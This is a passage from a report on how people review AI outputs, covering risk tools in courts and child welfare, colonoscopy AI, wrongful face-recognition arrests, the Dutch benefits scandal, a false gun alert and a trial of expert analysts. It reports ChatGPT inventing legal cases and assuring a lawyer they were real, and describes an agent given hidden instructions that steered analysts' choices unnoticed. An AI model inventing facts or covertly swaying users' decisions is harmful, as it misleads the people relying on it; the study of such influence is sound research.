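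The 1% may also understate the clerks' influence. They chose the interview answers before the computer calculated the profile, and AlgorithmWatch reports that decisions were sometimes adjusted to meet the unemployed person's expectations. If a clerk did this by picking a different answer, the log would contain no override. The government decided to abolish the system after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have defined what data the system could use.

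### A fault that exposed wrong scores

Researchers can learn more when they know which outputs were wrong. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this possible when it disclosed a fault in the tool that helps its child-welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova analysed the records in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

The tool gives each call a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will need to leave home or that someone will call about the child again. If the score for leaving home is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool scored some families as if parts of their history did not exist. The researchers later recalculated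 the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

Staff investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory and overrode the label on about a third, even though overriding it required approval. When a call had the label only because of a wrong score, they investigated 57%. They overrode wrong labels more often than right ones, but still followed most of the wrong ones. Some of those calls may have deserved an investigation anyway, because the errors were often small and a call that should have scored 17 is still worrying.

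Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case or provided services for more than half of the under-scored group, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the staff's choices, although nobody visited the families whose calls they turned away. For scores that were too high, the researchers found a clear difference only in the highest band.

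Staff did not ignore the tool, although working from the records alone would also have led them to investigate more of the under-scored calls. Before the county introduced the tool, they investigated 58% of the calls that a correct calculation would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They were about as likely to investigate these calls even when the displayed score was far too low. The tool may have prompted them to take the records more seriously in general, but this is uncertain because few scores were that far off.

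The study also defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the model should have calculated, not as one that is inaccurate about the child's safety. Its results are therefore encouraging about faults in the data but less informative about faults in the model. A member of staff can see the mistake if the computer counts no previous reports and the file contains four, but there is no such discrepancy if the computer counts all four and gives them too little weight.

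### When nobody sees the outcome

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score and a recommendation. The selective labels problem is severe here. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them (20%) miss a court date or get arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released. Of those 70, 12 missed a court date or were arrested again. The judge detained the other ten, so we don't know what they would have done, and the algorithm's total could have been from 12 to 22, or 15% to 27.5%. We therefore can't tell from the judge's records whether she did better or worse than the algorithm.

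Angelova, Dobbie and Yang faced this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Using just best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

They narrowed this range by using the way the court assigned cases. Defendants arrested at the same time and place went to one judge or another almost at random, so the judges dealt with similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their records show roughly how often such defendants get into trouble. By extending the trend across judges to an imaginary one who releases all of these defendants, the researchers could estimate what would have happened under the algorithm. They then calculated, for each judge,

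difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

where misconduct means missing court or being arrested again. Keeping the release rate equal matters because a lenient judge will release more risky people even if she ranks defendants perfectly.

The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

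People often defend human review by saying that the reader knows things the algorithm doesn't. These judges did have extra information, including details of the charge, signs of mental illness and whether the defendant was homeless. The better judges seem to have used it well. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

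The results depend on the extrapolation, which gave similar answers under several methods, and on the assumption that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, the only aim that city's law permitted. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best 10%, so a court could not simply use them to decide whose overrides to allow.

### Withholding the advice at random

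A log of overrides has no comparison group, because everyone whose decisions it records saw the output. Dane County, Wisconsin, created a comparison group by giving judges the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool, in a random half of first hearings. The tool uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release without a deposit.

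*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set cash bail, tool recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who saw the tool's recommendation made the choice it recommended in three-quarters of cases (right-hand column), while judges who hadn't seen it made the same choice 70% of the time. The advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). A deployer that reports a 75% acceptance rate as evidence of trust, or of blind deference, may mostly be measuring how often its staff would have agreed with the system anyway.

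Randomisation also gets round the unseen outcomes. If we count a decision as wrong when the judge releases someone who then misbehaves, or sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved, then

error rate = 2*m* + *b* − *r*

where *m* is the share of all defendants whom the judge releases and who then misbehave, *b* is the share given cash bail, and *r* is the share who would misbehave if released. Nobody can observe *r*, but chance decided which cases went into each group, so it should be about the same in both. It therefore cancels out when we subtract one error rate from the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

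The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%. Following the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, according to the study's estimates. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024 that newer systems have since overtaken, was also harsher than the judges when given the same information.

This need not contradict the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the algorithm to each judge's own release rate, which tested how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county issued them, and even a tool that ranks defendants well will recommend bail for too many people if officials set the threshold too low. The tools and the defendants also differed.

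*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial. The scores changed decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, the court granted release without a deposit to 45% when it had the tool and 58% when it didn't. But new crime, time in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. Of all defendants, 28% committed a new crime with the tool in use and 27% without it.

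Danser and colleagues offer two explanations. The scores separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on whether they had to pay. If so, crime would barely have fallen even if the scores had been perfect and judges had read them perfectly, so we can learn little from the trial about how carefully the judges read the scores.

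Other court records suggest that judges also use recommendations to protect themselves from blame. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges feeling less exposed when they can point to the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Judges overrode the tool less often during the campaign, which would have looked like growing confidence in it.

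### Skill after months of use

Human review also depends on readers keeping the ability to judge a case without the AI. If a doctor gradually loses that ability, the log may show only that she agrees with the system more often.

Colonoscopy allows a direct test because doctors perform some examinations with AI, which marks possible polyps on the video, and others without it. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the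 rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is a large drop, but the study can't establish that the doctors had lost skill. It had no group of doctors who never used AI, so a seasonal change or some other trend could have contributed. The patients may also have differed, because once a centre has AI, doctors might use it for the patients most likely to have polyps and examine lower-risk patients without it. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the examinations and still found lower odds of detection after the introduction of AI (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89), but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

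A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
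|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI's help. Their rate was also higher afterwards, probably because the patients differed, since the increase disappeared after adjustment. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). This does not fit well with a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss is still possible.

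The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps. A hospital that uses AI every day is more like the Polish centres, and it needs to know how its doctors will perform when the system fails.

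AI may even help people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily account for the result.

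### What a useful record would contain

Lenders, insurers and employers face the same questions as courts and hospitals. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff who stop noticing mistakes because the AI is usually right. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who more often overrode a screening test's recommendations made worse hires. A bank could not tell from its override rate alone whether staff were missing the AI's mistakes or overriding sound recommendations.

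Some evaluators now ask deployers for better records. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) recommended that the county clarify its override procedures and monitor the use of overrides and their effect on decisions.

The studies above suggest what the benefits office should record. Its log should keep each flag exactly as the caseworker saw it, because a later recalculation may give a different result, as it did in Allegheny County. The log should also include the caseworker's decision and how the claim turned out. Investigating a small random sample of unflagged claims would show how much fraud the system and the caseworkers both miss. Hiding the flag in another random sample would show what caseworkers decide without it. Both samples take resources, and hiding flags will let some frauds through, but without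 these samples the office can't tell whether caseworkers are relying on the flags or reaching the same conclusions independently.

### Why some trained staff catch more errors

Advice from deployed systems often changes people's decisions less than advice in experiments does. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The mammography experiment found much larger differences, partly because it compared right advice with wrong, whereas the Dane County figure measures how much advice of any quality changed decisions. Judges also see the same kinds of case every day and have settled views about them, unlike a volunteer who is new to both the task and the AI.

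Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have made better decisions if they had overridden the recommendations less often, just as the Danish physicians would have made better estimates if they had given the AI's result more weight.

The hotline staff in Allegheny County spotted errors better than many laboratory participants did, and their working conditions help explain why. They had heard the caller and could open the original records, which the fault had not damaged, whereas a participant listening to a recorded heart sound had no second source to consult. The staff's screen showed only a score, without the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that listing those facts might have revealed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the records.

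Access to other information is not enough, though. The judges had some and mostly used it badly. They had to predict what a defendant would do months later, which nothing in the report could settle, whereas a hotline worker could compare the score with a family's documented history. The Polish clerks had met the unemployed person face to face, but they lacked the time to act on what they learned and had little confidence that a supervisor would support them.

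The Allegheny staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A new caseworker at the benefits office may never have read a claim without a flag beside it. Before her managers rely on her to notice the system's errors, they could hide the flag on some files during her training and check her decisions against the payslips.

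## What inquiries and court files show about serious failures

When a decision based on an AI output does serious harm, investigators can often find out what the reader saw, what she took it to mean and what else she could have checked, which an override log leaves out. Four kinds of failure have unusually full records: wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches, a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, court filings that cite invented cases, and an armed police response to a teenager with a bag of crisps.

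### Why case files give no error rate

The CBS News report *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. It doesn't give the total number of arrests made using the technology, so we can't calculate an error rate. The count also leaves out anyone who never learned that the police had used face recognition. When a detective doubts a match and drops it, nobody has a reason to sue, so court files can't show how often people catch a system's errors.

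The people who give these accounts often have something at stake. A complaint sets out one side's allegations, a settlement usually ends a case before a court has decided who was at fault, and an agency that reviews its own conduct has a reputation to protect. Hindsight also makes a warning sign look more obvious than it did at the time. Case files are better at showing how a failure happened, especially where opposing sides agree on the sequence of events.

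### A possible match in Detroit

In 2018 a thief took watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The police had two blurry images from the shop's cameras, and a face-recognition search flagged Robert Williams's driving-licence photo as a likely match. Officers arrested him at his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for 30 hours, Metro Times reports.

A possible match is a reason to investigate further. Facial recognition software compares an image with every photo in a database and returns the most similar faces, whether or not the database includes the thief. Suppose the database covers five million people and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. A search will then return about five innocent people. Even if it also returns the thief, each match has only about a one-in-six chance of being him. Blurry images make mistakes more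 likely.

The document the police received carried a warning in capital letters that it was "not a positive identification", according to Kashmir Hill's 2020 *New York Times* report, *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. Investigators then put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She knew the thief only from the shop's video. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in those images, so she was likely to see the resemblance too. By treating her choice as confirmation, the police counted one piece of evidence twice, as the caseworker did with the irregular income. They needed evidence that didn't depend on his face, such as where he was on the day of the theft.

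A magistrate also had to approve the arrest warrant. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit accused the detective of misleading the magistrate by leaving facts out of the application. If so, the magistrate could not have corrected the detective's mistake, because the application hid how weak the evidence was. The suit also alleged that the city had no policy on face recognition and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it.

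Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its practice, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The ACLU lists the main terms in *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*. Police may not hold a line-up based on a face-recognition lead unless they also have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. Officers must receive training that covers the technology's higher rate of misidentifying people of colour. The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and the court can enforce the agreement for four years. The ACLU represented Williams, so its praise for the policy is not impartial, but the rule on line-ups addresses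 the double-counting in his case.

Lawsuits over similar arrests continued in 2026. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, describes a complaint that police in North Dakota treated an uncorroborated match as enough to arrest a woman. She spent six months in jail. ABC News, in *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (2026), reports a Florida man's suit against several agencies. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) finds that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made the same mistake by treating candidate results as probable cause.

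A written policy may not stop police from relying on a face recognition match to make an arrest. Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges in a lawsuit that police in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy of using face recognition only for leads, yet a detective relied on a match to arrest him for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, saying that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge also found that the detective does not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, the doctrine that often shields American officials from personal liability. The detective may therefore have to answer for his own reading of the match, whereas in Detroit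 the city paid. Vizcay Osorio has yet to prove his allegations at trial.

### Scores without reasons in the Netherlands

Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration, helps parents pay for childcare. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the national data protection authority, investigated. A risk-classification model scored applications, and staff reviewed the riskiest by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told these reviewers why a score was high.

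A high score was a reason to look at a file, but without the reasons behind it, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the score came from an implausible number of childcare hours or from something about the family. When it fined the finance minister, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the office had used applicants' nationality for one of the model's indicators without a lawful basis from at least March 2016 to October 2018. A reviewer who took a high score as evidence of something wrong could have been giving weight to nationality without knowing it.

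As with the benefits office's flags, sound decisions on each file would not have made the selection fair. Suppose one file in ten contains a mistake, regardless of nationality, and the office reviews 5% of Dutch applicants' files and 15% of other applicants' files. It would find mistakes in 0.5% of Dutch applicants' files and 1.5% of the others, so applicants without Dutch nationality would be three times as likely to face the consequences of a mistake.

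Those consequences could be ruinous. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal, describes how the office demanded whole years of benefit back from parents over small errors. The model was only one route to such a demand. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency the parents used, so the scores did not cause the whole scandal.

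Managers should have checked that the model's inputs were lawful before letting it choose whom to investigate, and somebody should have asked whether the penalty was proportionate to the mistake. In an impact assessment of the model, the Belastingdienst, the tax administration, found that access to the model's data was too broad and that logging was partly absent, so staff might have misused their rights to change or export data. Gaps in logging also make it harder for a later inquiry to work out who did what.

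The committee criticised the tax administration, the legislature and the administrative courts, which had for years upheld the harsh recovery rules. The government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the use of nationality. The state secretary for finance endorsed the authority's conclusions about nationality in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). A second fine, of €3.7 million, concerned a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters that covered 270,000 people, DutchNews.nl reported in *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Because a fine on a ministry comes out of public money, its effect is mostly political.

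The authority is still supervising the repair. In August 2025 it asked the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools, including whether they comply with the European rule on automated decisions, according to a finance ministry memo, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). The tax administration submitted the plan by the December deadline, and the authority sent its assessment, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), in February.

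### Citations to cases that don't exist

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases that supported his argument, and it produced names, citations and quotations for decisions that no court had made. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the document citing them because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court.

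Cases listed by a chatbot need to be looked up. Checking whether a case exists usually takes minutes in a legal database, so this error was easier to catch than most. But someone who believes an error is impossible has no reason to check. Schwartz told the judge he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. He did ask the chatbot, the source of the error, whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. When the court demanded copies, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented.

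In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also thought the matter would have looked quite different if the two lawyers had admitted the problem once the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find the cases.

Others made the same mistake despite the publicity. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against it. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such incidents. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), 1,545 in early June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). Charlotin therefore added about five cases a day between June and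 October 2026.

These figures are not an error rate either. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party, with or without a lawyer, had relied on invented material. Its growth could reflect wider use of chatbots, closer checking by courts and opponents, or both. Charlotin offers an automated citation checker with paid plans, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone can look up the decisions he lists.

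Lawyers who use specialised legal tools still need to check the citations. *Handling Hallucinations*, from UNC Law Library, cites a 2025 article which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents. Today's tools are newer and may hallucinate less, but lawyers who trust them more may also check their citations less often.

Under Rule 11 of the American federal rules of civil procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. A firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. Judges have applied these principles in different ways:

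- In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), the lawyer who had used AI to add invented cases paid $3,000 and lost permission to appear in the case. Two colleagues who had signed without reading the document paid $1,000 each.
- In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), one firm sent AI-generated research to another, which put it in a brief without checking it. The special master, an official appointed to handle part of the case, ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100 and did not sanction individual lawyers. He admitted that the false citations had almost persuaded him.
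- In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the judge considered a fine too weak. She reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar authorities. One was a practice leader who had not checked a colleague's work. She did not sanction the firm, which had taken reasonable steps to prevent the misconduct.

A lawyer who signs a filing is answerable for it even if somebody else used the chatbot. A firm's position depends more on whether its procedures failed or individuals ignored them. Courts are also less willing to accept ignorance as an excuse. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026) describes a judge who rejected that excuse outright, fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers who cite invented cases sometimes win because they were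 right on the merits.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. Gun Detect, a system sold by Omnilert that scans the school's camera footage, flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Omnilert's staff review alerts above a set threshold before the school sees them (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*), and they passed this one on.

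*October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement by the school district and the police, gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | District safety staff and a police official review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports it to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives to look for a suspicious person with a weapon |

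Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found a crisp packet.

An alert from this system was a reason to look at the picture. The state inspector general for education found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police, The Banner reported. The rest were not necessarily mistakes, since a camera could have picked up a toy. The students' lawyers say this alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. If so, someone who took that figure literally would have been far more alarmed than the system's history justified.

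The principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video on a phone. The inspector general found that zooming in this way could make someone miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who said that officers had already cleared the grounds. No one had spoken with the safety office to check the alert before calling the police.

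The district's account of the rules changed. The Banner reported that a spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should work directly with central security staff. The joint statement adds that principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes". If the spokesperson was unsure of the procedure, it is less surprising that a principal with a picture of an apparent gunman got it wrong. The district told the inspector general that it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but provided no attendance logs.

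Fifteen people received the notification, five from the schools and ten from the police. Sending alerts widely makes it more likely that somebody will see a real gun in time, but a cancellation then has to reach everyone who might act. If a dozen people each independently have a 5% chance of missing it, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director said that the county had had no false positives and that "principals are not security experts". The lack of false positives may partly reflect luck or how the county counts them, but alerting only the security team does leave fewer people who could act on a cancelled alert.

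Omnilert, the schools and the police each defended their own part. Omnilert said that the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun, and that it still looked like one to most people. Allen saw the image and disagreed. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of his hand and found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyses objects and not a person's race. That reasoning can't rule out different error rates between groups, because checking for them would require comparing false alerts. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called for help if the boys had been white, which examining the software can't answer.

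The schools and Omnilert both said that the technology had worked as intended. They have a point, because the system is supposed to flag possible guns for people to judge. The police department referred questions about the system to the schools, as BIN News noted in *Black Student Held At Gunpoint After AI System Mistakes Doritos For Gun* (2025). It said that its officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". But that information had changed before it reached the officers. Trained staff had already ruled out a gun, yet the officers were told of a suspicious person with a weapon, which gave them little reason to suspect a false alarm.

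The district retrained administrators and accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which include reviewing how many people receive alerts. On 17 November 2026 four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. According to *Omnilert*, a summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, the students want damages and a ban on such systems until the county has proper procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The committee's press release, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), alleges that officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. These are one side's claims, and whether anyone will owe damages is undecided. The plaintiffs and the district do agree that staff cancelled the alert before the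 principal raised the alarm.

### Could the reader have doubted the output?

| Reader | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit detective | A written warning, and the means to look for other evidence | More than a year between theft and arrest | Could have kept investigating |
| Dutch reviewers | The file, but not the reasons for the score | Unclear | Could check the file, but under harsh recovery rules |
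| Lawyers in *Mata* | Could have looked up every case | Ample, including after the other side's warning | Full |
| Kenwood principal | The video, and a cancellation that was easy to miss | Seemed urgent, though the alert was 13 minutes old | Could contact safety staff; was not supposed to start a police response alone |
| Officers at Kenwood | A report of a weapon, without the cancellation | Very little | Could judge the scene for themselves |

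The detective and the lawyers had the information, time and authority to check, but didn't. Employers often promise these three things when they describe human review as a safeguard, but such provisions do little for a reader who has no doubts. A compulsory step, such as attaching a copy of each cited case, doesn't depend on anyone being suspicious. A second reader is not enough if she sees only the same evidence. The contractor in Detroit agreed with the software, and LoDuca signed what Schwartz had written. The European Union's requirement that two people verify some biometric matches will face the same problem unless the second person has independent evidence.

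By contrast, more scepticism would have done little to help the Dutch reviewers unless they also knew the reasons for the score. The principal at Kenwood needed to see the correct answer that somebody else had already reached.

Responsibility was easiest to assign where a named person had signed for the output, as in the legal cases. In other cases, the organisation using the system was mostly held responsible first. Providers rarely have been. Williams did not sue the company behind the face-recognition software, the fines in the legal cases were imposed on lawyers and firms, and the Dutch tax administration ran its own model. The Kenwood suit is unusual because it targets a provider, Omnilert. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents it as a test of providers' liability for false alarms. Omnilert may be easier to hold responsible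 than most providers, because the students allege that its employees also looked at the picture and missed the error.

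## Experiments on how people justify AI-assisted decisions and whom others blame

Investigators worked out what happened in the *Mata* filing and the Kenwood alert partly by asking the people involved to explain themselves. A tribunal does the same when it asks a caseworker why she suspended a claim. The process depends on her giving a true account of her decision and on the tribunal judging that account fairly. Researchers have run experiments on both. They can introduce something that influences people's decisions and check whether they mention it, or change one fact about a case and check whether others assign blame differently.

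### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Many experts now hand their coding and calculations to an AI agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the experts still make the decisions that matter. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial for Anthropic, which makes the agent they used. The researchers asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The board would extend the service to all members if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and discontinue it otherwise.

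The board had not said what it meant by productivity, so each analyst had to make four choices:

- measure yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost
- compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed over the same period, or compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences
- estimate the effect on farms that had joined, or on the whole membership
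- count every farm equally, or give more weight to large producers

For each choice, a competent analyst could defend either option. Each choice could also move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Without the analysts' knowledge, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

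They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The rate ranged from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for the measure of productivity, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). But a coin flip would match half of the analysts' choices even if they all ignored the agent. To measure its influence, the researchers compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative:

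effect of the agent = 0.86 − (1 − 0.86) = 0.72

or 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin settled about 72 choices in every 100, and the analysts would have made the other 28 the same way whatever the agent favoured.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that the agent stated its preference before the analyst did in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts had already expressed a preference in 38 instances, and they switched in 60% of those where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan, and still gave way when the agent recommended something else on two points. The cases are few, but they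 suggest that having a view beforehand gives limited protection against a good opposing argument.

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference on the final recommendation, but its direct influence here was weaker. 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), which falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. But the agent had already influenced the choices that produced the analysts' estimates. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the four earlier coin flips alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

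The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one, and registering late makes that safeguard less convincing. The delay hardly matters for the coin flip's 72-point effect, but it is a bigger concern for the borderline result on the recommendation and for the exploratory prediction, which another team should try to reproduce.

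### What the explanations left out

Afterwards, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversation with the agent. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on every choice were about as confident in their conclusions as those who had departed from it at least once (71 and 73 out of 100).

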